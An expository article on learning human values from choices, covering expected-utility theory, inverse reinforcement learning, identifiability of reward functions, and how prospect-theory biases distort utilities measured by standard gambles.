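# Learning human values from choices: how biases in the teacher, the data and the learner enter the learned utility function

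## Background: teachers, learners and utility functions

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people care about from their choices and express it in a form a machine can act on. That form is usually a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Two fields have pursued the idea separately. Economists have estimated preferences from choices since the 1970s, largely to forecast how people would respond to a new tax or price. Computer scientists call the problem inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of recovering a goal from behaviour that is optimal for achieving it. Rawat and Rust survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and find that they have converged on similar mathematics.

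Suppose a software assistant watches a woman book her holidays for several years and then has to book one for her. It has a record of the trips the booking site offered, their prices, and the trips she took. It cannot directly observe what she likes, and next year's offers will differ. She is the teacher, the person whose choices the system observes. The assistant is the learner, the system that infers a utility function from those choices. A teacher can also be a group, such as all the site's customers.

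### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

To prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam is to find Bangkok the more desirable of the two. Theorists disagree about how preference relates to choice. Revealed preference theory, a tradition in economics, equates them, so a person prefers whatever she is disposed to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. If choices are preferences, nobody can choose against her own preferences, and a learner has no mistakes to correct. Anyone who thinks a traveller booked the wrong holiday by her own standards has to treat her preferences as underlying her choices and hidden from the learner.

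If she ranks Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff, any three increasing numbers represent that ranking. Such an ordinal utility function is enough for choosing among outcomes that are certain, but not for choosing among gambles. For example, a coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first flip ranks higher. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second flip now averages 5 and ranks above the first.

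Decision theorists call any option with known probabilities over its outcomes a lottery, whether or not anybody is gambling. A standby ticket that takes the traveller to Cardiff with probability 3/4, and otherwise to Amsterdam, is a lottery in this sense. Its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

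Suppose she is indifferent between this ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, the ticket is worth 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok. If she had instead been indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was one in ten, Bangkok would be worth only 1/10, slightly more than Amsterdam. Her choices under risk therefore contain information about how far apart the three cities are in utility, which her ranking alone does not.

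### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The calculation for Bangkok assumes that she weighs lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what must be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. Modern textbooks give four conditions, or axioms, though Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that these are not exactly the originals.

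- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept for two pension plans. It is harder to accept for curing cancer against eradicating poverty, where she may have no settled view.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence is the "money pump". Someone who would swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up with what she had at the start, minus the payment, and is ready to go round again.
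- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is then so terrible that she would refuse every gamble containing it. Many people think they would never risk death for £10, yet they will cross a road to pick up a £10 note.
- Independence: if she mixes each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, her preference between them does not change. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) has an example with two coins. One pays an apple on heads and the other a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. The chocolate is common to both, so a person who prefers apples should prefer the apple coin. Critics have attacked this axiom more than the others, and Maurice Allais devised a well-known pair of choices in which many people violate it.

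Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If she violates even one axiom, no such function exists, so any function a learner returns will misdescribe some of her preferences.

The proof builds the utility function much as the standby ticket gave a number to Bangkok. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the worst and the best, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing each prize in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. For example, a half chance of Bangkok and a half chance of Amsterdam becomes a 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, and 3/8 is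 also the lottery's expected utility. This last step assumes that only the overall probabilities matter, however many stages of chance produce them. Stefánsson lists that assumption as a separate, often forgotten axiom.

The resulting function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be 4. Any other function u′ that represents the same preferences has the form u′ = a·u + b, with a positive. For a single teacher, the choice of zero point and unit makes no difference to which option comes out best. But a learner that adds up or averages the utilities of several teachers has to put them on a common scale, and the axioms do not supply one. Two travellers can make identical choices even though one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

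Utilities describe preferences numerically. They are not amounts of pleasure, and the theorem does not imply that anybody computes them. Someone who maximises expected utility can still be averse to risk with money. In Stefánsson's example, a cautious person turns down an even bet to win or lose £5,000, which pays nothing on average. Suppose she has £10,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. Keeping her money gives her a utility of 100, while the bet has an expected utility of about 96.6, the average of √15,000 and √5,000, so she maximises expected utility by refusing. A traveller who always pays extra for the refundable ticket may be doing the same, and in that case the learner should learn her caution too.

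### Choices over time

Holidays come round every year, and an expensive one now leaves less money for the next. To describe linked decisions, economists and computer scientists both use the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, perhaps, her savings and remaining leave), the actions open to her in each state, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, that is, to each action in each state. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. The value of a course of action is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

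r₀ + β·r₁ + β²·r₂ + …

Suppose the traveller can take a trip worth 10 this year, or save up and take one worth 12 next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 10.8 and she should wait. With 0.8 it is worth 9.6 and she should go now. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each state, possibly at random. "Go whenever savings exceed £2,000" is a policy. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, which is a different sense.)

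A reward function is a utility function for behaviour over time, but a person can have a utility function without having a reward function. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses it alongside the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, the theorem's four axioms yield only a utility function over whole histories, in which the worth of a trip may depend on everything that came before it. Breaking that utility into rewards for single steps requires a further axiom. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) show that if preferences are memoryless, so that the past has no bearing on how the person ranks possible futures, then utility consists of a reward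 for each step and a multiplier on whatever follows. An ordinary sum of rewards requires a stronger constraint on preferences. A traveller who tires of beaches after two beach holidays in a row does not have memoryless preferences, unless the description of the state includes her recent trips.

Some process of deciding connects what a person wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the planner and define it as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. An observer can see at most the policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality. A perfect planner would return the best policy for any reward function, while the planner of someone who never thinks more than a month ahead returns worse policies for the same rewards.

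The learner therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the planner turns a utility or reward function into choices. Most methods assume either that the teacher always picks the best option or that she is noisily rational, meaning she picks better options more often.

Bias and random error are both departures from the behavioural model, but only bias is systematic. If the traveller misjudges prices at random, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, her errors will largely cancel over a hundred bookings, provided the learner allows for some scatter. If she always overlooks the baggage fee on cheap flights, she repeats the mistake in every booking, and a learner that does not account for this will grow steadily more confident that she does not mind paying for baggage. Bias in this sense is relative to the model, since a learner that correctly models the overlooked fee can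 interpret her choices without being misled.

### Why learn values instead of copying behaviour

The assistant could avoid most of this machinery by imitating the traveller, which means predicting what she would do in each situation and doing that. Rawat and Rust point out that an advantage of imitation is that it requires no assumption that her choices were any good. But an assistant that copies her faithfully also overlooks the baggage fee. *What is ambitious value learning?*, the opening essay of a series on the subject, concludes that, in general, imitation can at best match human performance. A system that learned what people care about and pursued it more capably than they do could exceed human performance.

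Imitation also fails for options that are missing from the record. If the site starts to sell night trains, the assistant has no such bookings to copy, but a utility function over cost, comfort and travel time can still rank them. Ng and Russell had this in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018). Alexander also explains that designers do not just write the function by hand because, for a self-driving car, they would have to list every behaviour that matters and weight each one, including exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

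Rawat and Rust describe a case where copying past behaviour would not have helped. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour shows little about how buyers would respond to a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol makes most citizens better off, raises more revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. The accuracy of this forecast depends on the accuracy of the estimated preferences. Barnes and colleagues applied the approach on a much larger scale to Google Maps. They used 110 million trips to estimate a function with 360 million parameters for how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery,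 and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

To do better than the teacher, the learner needs a good model of the mistakes people make, because it has to decide which choices to learn from and which to correct. This requirement comes up repeatedly in the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?* With a bad model, the assistant may book holidays that the traveller would hate, whereas an assistant that only copied her choices would have kept booking her usual ones.

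### Where error enters

Error can enter through the teacher, the data or the learner. Teachers have biases. For example, the traveller overlooks baggage fees, and the assistant infers that she does not mind them. The data depend on the data-generating policy, which determines which options were offered, which behaviour was recorded and what followed it. A booking site that always lists beach resorts at the top, for example, will record many beach holidays. The learner starts with a prior, a weighting of the possible utility functions before it has seen any choices, and the prior fills in whatever the choices leave open. An assistant that starts out expecting thrift will assume that the traveller would turn down a first-class sleeper, even if no site has ever offered her one.

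## How choices are turned into a utility function, and what they leave open

If the traveller maximises expected utility, an assistant can infer her utility function from her choices. How much of the function it can infer depends on whether it may ask her questions or only watch, and on how consistently she chooses.

### The standard gamble

The most direct method is to ask her about gambles. Decision analysts call this the standard gamble, and we used it to give Bangkok a utility of 3/4. Suppose the site adds Dublin. The assistant keeps Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, and offers her a choice between Dublin for certain and a ticket that takes her to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam. It varies p until she finds the two options equally good, and that value of p is Dublin's utility.

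Few people could name p straight away, but the assistant can search for it. If she picks Dublin when p is 0.5, Dublin's utility is at least 0.5. If she then picks the ticket at 0.75, and again at 0.625, Dublin's utility is between 0.5 and 0.625. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers narrow it to an interval less than 0.01 wide. Every further destination needs its own series of questions against the same two anchors.

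The method needs a teacher who can answer hypothetical questions and who takes the stated probabilities at face value. Many people do not take them at face value, and the assistant then assigns Dublin the wrong utility, however many questions it asks.

### Choices as inequalities

An assistant that has only the booking record can still use the logic of the search. Each booking shows that the chosen option had at least as high an expected utility as every option she passed over. If she booked Dublin over a ticket with p = 0.5, and another time booked a ticket with p = 0.75 over Dublin, then u(Dublin) lies between 0.5 and 0.75. With many outcomes, each choice gives a linear inequality in their utilities. The utility functions that satisfy every inequality form a region, and each new choice either shrinks this region or leaves it unchanged. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit took this approach in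 2001, combining the inequalities with a prior over utility functions.

The region stops shrinking when new choices repeat old comparisons. A thousand more bookings in which she prefers Dublin to a ticket with p = 0.3 would leave the range at 0.5 to 0.75.

Ng and Russell's original method for inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea to behaviour over time. It looks for reward functions under which the observed policy is at least as good as every alternative. Some useless functions always pass this test. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the examples of a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, and a reward given only for doing what the teacher did. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. A rule of this kind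 might put Dublin at 0.625, where the smaller of the two utility gaps is as large as possible, although the teacher's choices fit 0.55 just as well.

A single mistaken choice can also make the inequalities impossible to satisfy. If she is tired one evening and books Dublin over a ticket with p = 0.8, Dublin must be worth both at least 0.8 and at most 0.75, so no utility function fits. Rawat and Rust give this as one reason researchers moved to probabilistic models. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the learner's description of the options always leaves out something the teacher cared about.

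### Noisily rational choice

A noisily rational teacher chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. For two options A and B, this gives

P(A over B) = exp(k·u(A)) / [exp(k·u(A)) + exp(k·u(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−k·(u(A) − u(B)))]

Economists call this the logit model, and statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry formula. The number k measures how consistently she chooses. At k = 0 she flips a coin, and as k grows she approaches a perfect maximiser. Only the gap between the two utilities matters. With k = 1:

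| Utility gap | How often she chooses the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

A learner reads the table from right to left. Solving the formula for the gap gives

u(A) − u(B) = (1/k)·ln[P / (1 − P)]

If she picks a beach hotel over a station hotel 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so with k = 1 the beach hotel's utility is about 1 higher. With k = 2, the same 73% would imply a gap of only about 0.5, because choice frequencies determine the product of k and the gap but not either one separately. Setting k to 1 means that utility is measured relative to how inconsistent her choices are.

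The formula can be derived even if the teacher makes no mistakes. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust trace to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s, each option's total value is its utility plus a random term that she can see but the observer cannot. The term might reflect, for example, a friend staying near the station that week. If these terms follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, choosing the option with the highest total produces exactly the logit probabilities. Other researchers treat the randomness as error. For a single choice, both interpretations predict the same frequencies, so an observer cannot tell from the record alone whether her nights at the station hotel were mistakes that a helpful assistant should correct.

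For linked decisions, the value of an action has to include what follows it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three behavioural models that most methods use:

- The optimal teacher always takes an action with the highest value.
- The Boltzmann-rational teacher applies the logit formula to each action's value, calculated as if she will choose perfectly from then on.
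- The maximum-causal-entropy teacher maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Her probabilities also follow a logit formula, but the values in it allow for her own future randomness.

Skalse and Abate explain the appeal of the entropy model with two train journeys. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster if the passenger makes every connection. A passenger who knows she sometimes makes mistakes has a reason to take the direct train.

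### Estimating the utilities

Suppose she chose between the two hotels 100 times and took the beach hotel 73 times. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the utility gap is the value that makes these choices most probable. Their probability is proportional to P⁷³·(1 − P)²⁷, which is highest at P = 0.73, so the estimated gap is 0.99 when k is 1. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the estimate, is about 0.23. It shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so with 10,000 choices it would be about 0.023.

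When decisions are linked, the learner has no simple formula to invert. Rawat and Rust describe a standard procedure with two loops. The inner loop takes a candidate reward function and solves the whole decision problem to find the choice probabilities it implies. The outer loop calculates how probable the recorded choices are under that reward function, adjusts it and starts again. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm raises the weight on beach days when her recorded trips contain more of them than the current weights predict. It stops when the predictions match the record on every feature. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied a method of this family to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in held-out data.

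Bayesian estimation gives every candidate utility function a weight. It multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probability of the observed choices under that candidate, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the learner starts with equal weight on gaps of 0, 1 and 3, and she takes the beach hotel 7 times out of 10. The probability of that sequence is about 0.00098 if the gap is 0, 0.00217 if it is 1 and 0.00008 if it is 3, so the new weights are 30%, 67% and 2%. After 70 beach bookings out of 100, the weight on a gap of 1 exceeds 99.9%. The true gap may well be 0.85, which fits the 70% rate better, but its weight will stay at zero however many choices the learner observes, because its prior weight was zero.

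Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. They also showed, as Rawat and Rust recount, that Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among candidate reward functions gives the same answer as a Bayesian learner whose prior favours reward functions that are zero almost everywhere, so the rule contained an unstated prior.

### Why some random error helps

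Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less consistent teacher is often more informative than a more consistent one. In their set-up, a learner shows pairs of items to teachers who follow the logit formula with different, known values of k. Before each question, the learner selects the teacher whose answer should improve its estimate most. Selecting teachers this way worked better than always asking the most rational one.

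They explain the result with an example in which item A is only slightly better than item B. A perfectly rational teacher picks A every time, just as she would if A were vastly better, so her choices show which item she prefers but not how strongly. A teacher who sometimes confuses items of similar value will occasionally pick B, and the frequency of these mistakes shows that the gap is small.

Too much noise is useless as well. The statistical information that one choice gives about the gap is k²·P·(1 − P), and the number of choices a learner needs for a given precision is inversely proportional to it. For a gap of 1, the information is 0.20 at k = 1, peaks at about 0.44 when k is near 2.4, where the teacher picks the better item 92% of the time, and falls to 0.005 at k = 10. Learning the gap to the same precision would take almost a hundred times as many choices from a teacher with k =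 10 as from one with k near 2.4.

A teacher's errors can reveal strength of preference when they follow a known formula. Barnett and colleagues give the learner each teacher's k in advance, and with the wrong k it would misestimate every difference in utility. A perfectly consistent person can also reveal strength of preference by choosing among gambles, as the standard gamble shows, but not by choosing among outcomes that are certain.

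### Zero point, scale and potential shaping

Suppose the traveller follows the assumed model exactly, and the learner has the correct values of k and the discount factor and enough observations to determine how often she takes each action in each state. Several reward functions would still fit her behaviour perfectly. Researchers call this partial identifiability, and further observation in the same environment does not reduce it.

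As with any utility function, the choices do not determine the zero point. They also do not determine the scale if the learner does not know k, because doubling every utility and halving k leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

Counting the unknowns shows that more than this remains open. With n states and m actions in each, a reward function consists of n·m numbers. The policy gives only n·(m − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. For three states with two actions each, the learner must recover six rewards from three frequencies. Cao and colleagues showed that, for the maximum-causal-entropy teacher, the missing n numbers are the state values, which measure how good it is for her to be in each state. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy, so her behaviour does not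 restrict the state values.

This is because she may take an action often either because she enjoys it or because it leads somewhere she likes, and its frequency does not show which. Setting every state value to zero gives an extreme case, which Rawat and Rust also discuss. With k = 1, the reward for each action is then the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. This reward function fits the record perfectly, but it describes a woman who cares nothing about the future and likes each action exactly as much as her habits suggest.

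Potential shaping is the general way to move reward between the present and the future without changing behaviour. Pick any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then replace the reward R for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + β·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where β is the discount factor. For an example with three states, let the traveller start at home and end in Cardiff, either directly or through Bristol. The discount factor is 0.9. Give Bristol a potential of −10 and the other two states a potential of 0.

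| | Home to Bristol | Bristol to Cardiff | Home to Cardiff, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward R | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Shaped reward R′ | −7 | 14 | 5 |

The route through Bristol is worth 2 + 0.9·4 = 5.6 under R and −7 + 0.9·14 = 5.6 under R′, and the direct train is worth 5 under both. A traveller who mildly enjoys both legs therefore makes the same choices, with the same frequencies, as one who dreads going to Bristol but is overjoyed to leave it.

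This works because each potential enters the total twice, with a plus sign when she arrives in a state and a minus sign when she leaves it one step later. The discount factor makes the two cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route from that start. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Even a complete set of standard gambles would not remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate show that if a teacher ranked every possible lottery over whole histories, her reward function would still be determined only up to potential shaping and a positive scale factor.

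### Redistribution over next states

A second ambiguity arises when an action has an uncertain result. The standby ticket leads to Cardiff with probability 3/4 and otherwise to Amsterdam, and the reward for using it may depend on where she ends up. If the reward is 8 for Cardiff and 0 for Amsterdam, the ticket is worth 6 on average. If it is 4 for Cardiff and 12 for Amsterdam, the average is also 3/4·4 + 1/4·12 = 6. Her decision to buy the ticket depends only on the average, so it cannot show which city she was hoping for. Skalse and Abate call such a change in rewards a redistribution of reward over next states.

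The standard gamble avoids the problem by assuming that Cardiff has the same utility whether it is certain or a possible outcome of any lottery. But a general reward function can assign different rewards to reaching Cardiff by standby and on a confirmed seat. If it does, her choices of confirmed seats give no information about the standby ticket.

### Harmless at home, harmful elsewhere

These ambiguities are harmless as long as the assistant uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. They also prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy teacher determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. An assistant with the right model and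 enough data may therefore learn a reward function that looks very different from the teacher's, but the two functions will rank all policies in the same order.

An optimal teacher, who always takes the best option, reveals less. A traveller who chooses this way books Cardiff whenever Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are all on sale, so she never shows how she ranks Amsterdam and Bangkok. Her behaviour is enough to recover the best policies but not the order of the rest, except in trivial environments with one state and two actions. If several actions are equally good and she uses only one of them, her behaviour isn't enough to identify all the best policies either.

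Shaped rewards may not transfer to a new environment, because shaping with one discount factor does not cancel under another. In the Bristol example, suppose the assistant plans with a discount factor of 0.8. Under the original rewards, the route through Bristol is worth 2 + 0.8·4 = 5.2, which still beats the direct train. Under the shaped rewards R′, it is worth −7 + 0.8·14 = 4.2, so an assistant that had learned R′ would book the direct train.

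Redistribution fails in the same way when transition probabilities change. If the standby ticket's chance of reaching Cardiff drops from 3/4 to 1/4, its worth falls from 6 to 2 under the first set of rewards (8 and 0) but rises from 6 to 10 under the second (4 and 12). Even a small change in the odds can reverse a choice. Rewards of 106 for Cardiff and −294 for Amsterdam also average 6 at the old odds. If the chance of Cardiff slips to 0.74, this average drops to 2, while the average of 8 and 0 drops only to 5.92. If a sure alternative is worth 5, the ticket is still better under the rewards of 8 and 0, but the alternative is now better under the rewards of 106 and −294.

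Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are possible under all three standard models. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret is the value lost by acting on one function when the other is correct. A small distance guarantees that worst-case regret is low, and a large distance means that it is high. For any behaviour the learner has observed, the reward functions that fit it can be as far as 1 apart in any environment with different transition probabilities, even if the probabilities differ only slightly and in a single state. The same is true if the discount factor differs, provided that the teacher's actions have some influence on what happens next.

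One of their illustrations is a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right, the one above that square or the one below it. One reward function assigns 1 to each of these three squares. Another assigns −1 to the square directly to the right and 2 to each of the other two, so the average reward is 1 under both functions. Both reverse the signs for steps to the left, so an agent maximizing either function goes right on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step lands straight ahead, an agent maximizing the second function goes left.

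These worst-case results show that a fitting reward function can fail badly after a move, but not how often a particular learner would choose such a function. The theorems also allow any reward function, and ruling some out can help. For example, redistribution by itself is impossible if reward may depend on the state and action but not on the next state. Rawat and Rust point out that shaping still causes failures in that case, because the shaped reward for an action includes the average potential of the next states, which changes with the transition probabilities.

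Economists often settle what choices leave open by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero, which determines the rewards for reading on. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model fits past behaviour just as well but may mispredict what readers would do under new prices.

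Restrictions of this kind can matter in practice. Fu and colleagues (2018) designed a method that learns the shaping term separately from the reward and then discards the shaping term. They proved that the method recovers the true reward up to a constant when the environment is deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust report a test in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot learned a new crawling gait using the reward function from their method, while a rival method that only matched the original behaviour failed completely.

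Without further assumptions, the learner needs some way to choose among the candidate reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. The first takes any reward function that fits, and often fails in new settings. The second chooses the policy whose worst result across all the candidates is least bad, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The third averages over the candidates, so the outcome depends on how the prior weights them. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, with a prior designed not to favour any particular behaviour.

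### Watching the teacher in several environments

Observing choices in a second environment can distinguish between reward functions that more observation in the first cannot. Suppose the traveller chooses between the two routes to Cardiff with k = 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, both reward functions in the table predict that she goes through Bristol 65% of the time. At 0.8, the original function predicts 55% and the shaped one 31%. An assistant that saw both cases could also calculate the reward for travelling from Bristol to Cardiff. The gap in value between the routes is 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The difference of 0.4 equals the 0.1 change in discount factor times that reward, so the reward is 4. The learner still cannot detect a constant added to the rewards for both ways of leaving home, but that constant does not affect any choice.

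Cao and colleagues prove a general version, in which the learner can recover a teacher's reward function up to a constant if she acts on it under two different discount factors, or in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues define "sufficiently different" exactly in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In each environment, the reward functions that fit the teacher's choices correspond to the possible lists of state values, with one value per state. For a reward function to fit both environments, a list from each must produce it, which gives a set of linear equations with 2n unknowns for n states. The reward function can be recovered up to a constant exactly when these equations leave one degree of freedom. Rawat and Rust note another result from the same work, in which a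 learned reward function transfers successfully even though the data do not fully identify it.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an experimenter who rearranges a maze and watches how the same agent behaves each time. No experiment can remove some of the ambiguity about the agent's rewards, such as their scale. Other ambiguity exists because the observed behaviour happens to be optimal under several different reward functions, and an experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to eliminate it. If only certain environments are possible, simply picking the most informative one at each step comes close to the best use of a fixed number of experiments.

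The theorems about two environments assume that the learner knows the teacher's policy exactly in each. In practice the learner has only demonstrations, and each one takes effort to collect. A robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or mass of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every new demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. The learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations where it expects to learn the most. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward function.

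Villin and colleagues also prove how fast the error falls when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the learner knows how noisy the teacher is. After n rounds of demonstrations, the value lost by acting on the learned reward function in any of the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, no matter how many environments there are. In an environment outside that set, the error falls at the same rate, but only down to a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove. If the teacher is not optimal in the way the learner assumes, an additional error remains, proportional to how far her behaviour falls short.

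## When the teacher's choices are systematically biased

A standard gamble measures utility correctly only if the teacher treats a 90 percent chance as a 90 percent chance, and many people do not. In most experiments, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this pattern into prospect theory. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) calls prospect theory the main descriptive theory of decision under risk, meaning a theory of how people choose rather than how they should choose.

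In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight w(p) that a person gives to a stated probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman found a median γ of 0.61, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 |
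| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

Suppose the traveller weights probabilities in this way, and finds Dublin as good as a ticket that takes her to Cardiff with probability 0.90 and otherwise to Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, the ticket and Dublin both have utility 0.71 for her. The assistant assumes that she maximises expected utility, so it records 0.90 for Dublin. For any other destination, the left column of the table shows the utility the assistant would record, and the right column shows her actual utility. The two agree somewhere between 0.30 and 0.40. The recorded utilities are too high above that point and too low below it.

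More answers of the same kind do not correct the bias. If she is noisily rational with k = 10 and the assistant repeats the question 100 times, she picks each option about half the time. The estimate is then about 0.90, with a standard error of 0.02. After 10,000 answers the standard error is 0.002, and the true value of 0.71 is 95 standard errors away. The assistant has no reason to suspect a problem, because a utility of 0.90 fits her answers perfectly.

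The error carries over to choices that involve no risk. Health economists use standard gambles to value health states on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and they commonly multiply the result by the number of years a patient spends in that state. If a patient's utility for living with back pain is 0.71 but the gamble yields 0.90, ten years with the pain count as 9 healthy years instead of 7.1. A learner deciding for her would reject a treatment that gave her 8 years in full health, although she would prefer that to ten years with the pain.

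### Questions that should give the same answer

The bias shows up when a learner measures the same utility in two ways. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) devised a test of this kind that no one can fail because of probability weighting alone, in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*. Suppose a man judges £400 for certain to be as good as a 50 percent chance of £1,000. The experimenter later asks him what chance of £1,000 would be as good as £400 for certain. He should answer 50 percent. Even if he gives a 50 percent chance a weight of only 0.42, he does so both times, so his answers still match.

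Hershey and Schoemaker found that people's answers were seriously inconsistent in all four of their experiments. The size of the inconsistency depended on how cautious people were to begin with and on whether the questions concerned gains or losses. They considered random error as an explanation and showed that it can distort a utility function systematically when errors carry over from one answer to the next, but not in the pattern they had observed.

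Their preferred explanation is a shift in the reference point, the outcome from which people measure gains and losses. A man who has to find a gamble as good as £400 starts to think of that money as his. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain £600 at the risk of losing £400. People tend to mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, and Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate was that losses count 2.25 times as much. He therefore demands a higher chance of winning, and the learner records too high a utility for £400.

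### Correcting the answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed corrections for both biases. Let u be Dublin's utility. If the traveller takes Dublin as her reference point, Cardiff is a gain of 1 − u and Amsterdam is a loss of u. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u

Solving for u gives

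u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)]

Here w⁺ is the weighting curve for gains, w⁻ is a similar curve for losses, with γ = 0.69, and λ = 2.25. At p = 0.90, the weight on the gain is 0.71 and the weight on the loss is 0.17, so Dublin's utility is 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 · 0.17), or about 0.65.

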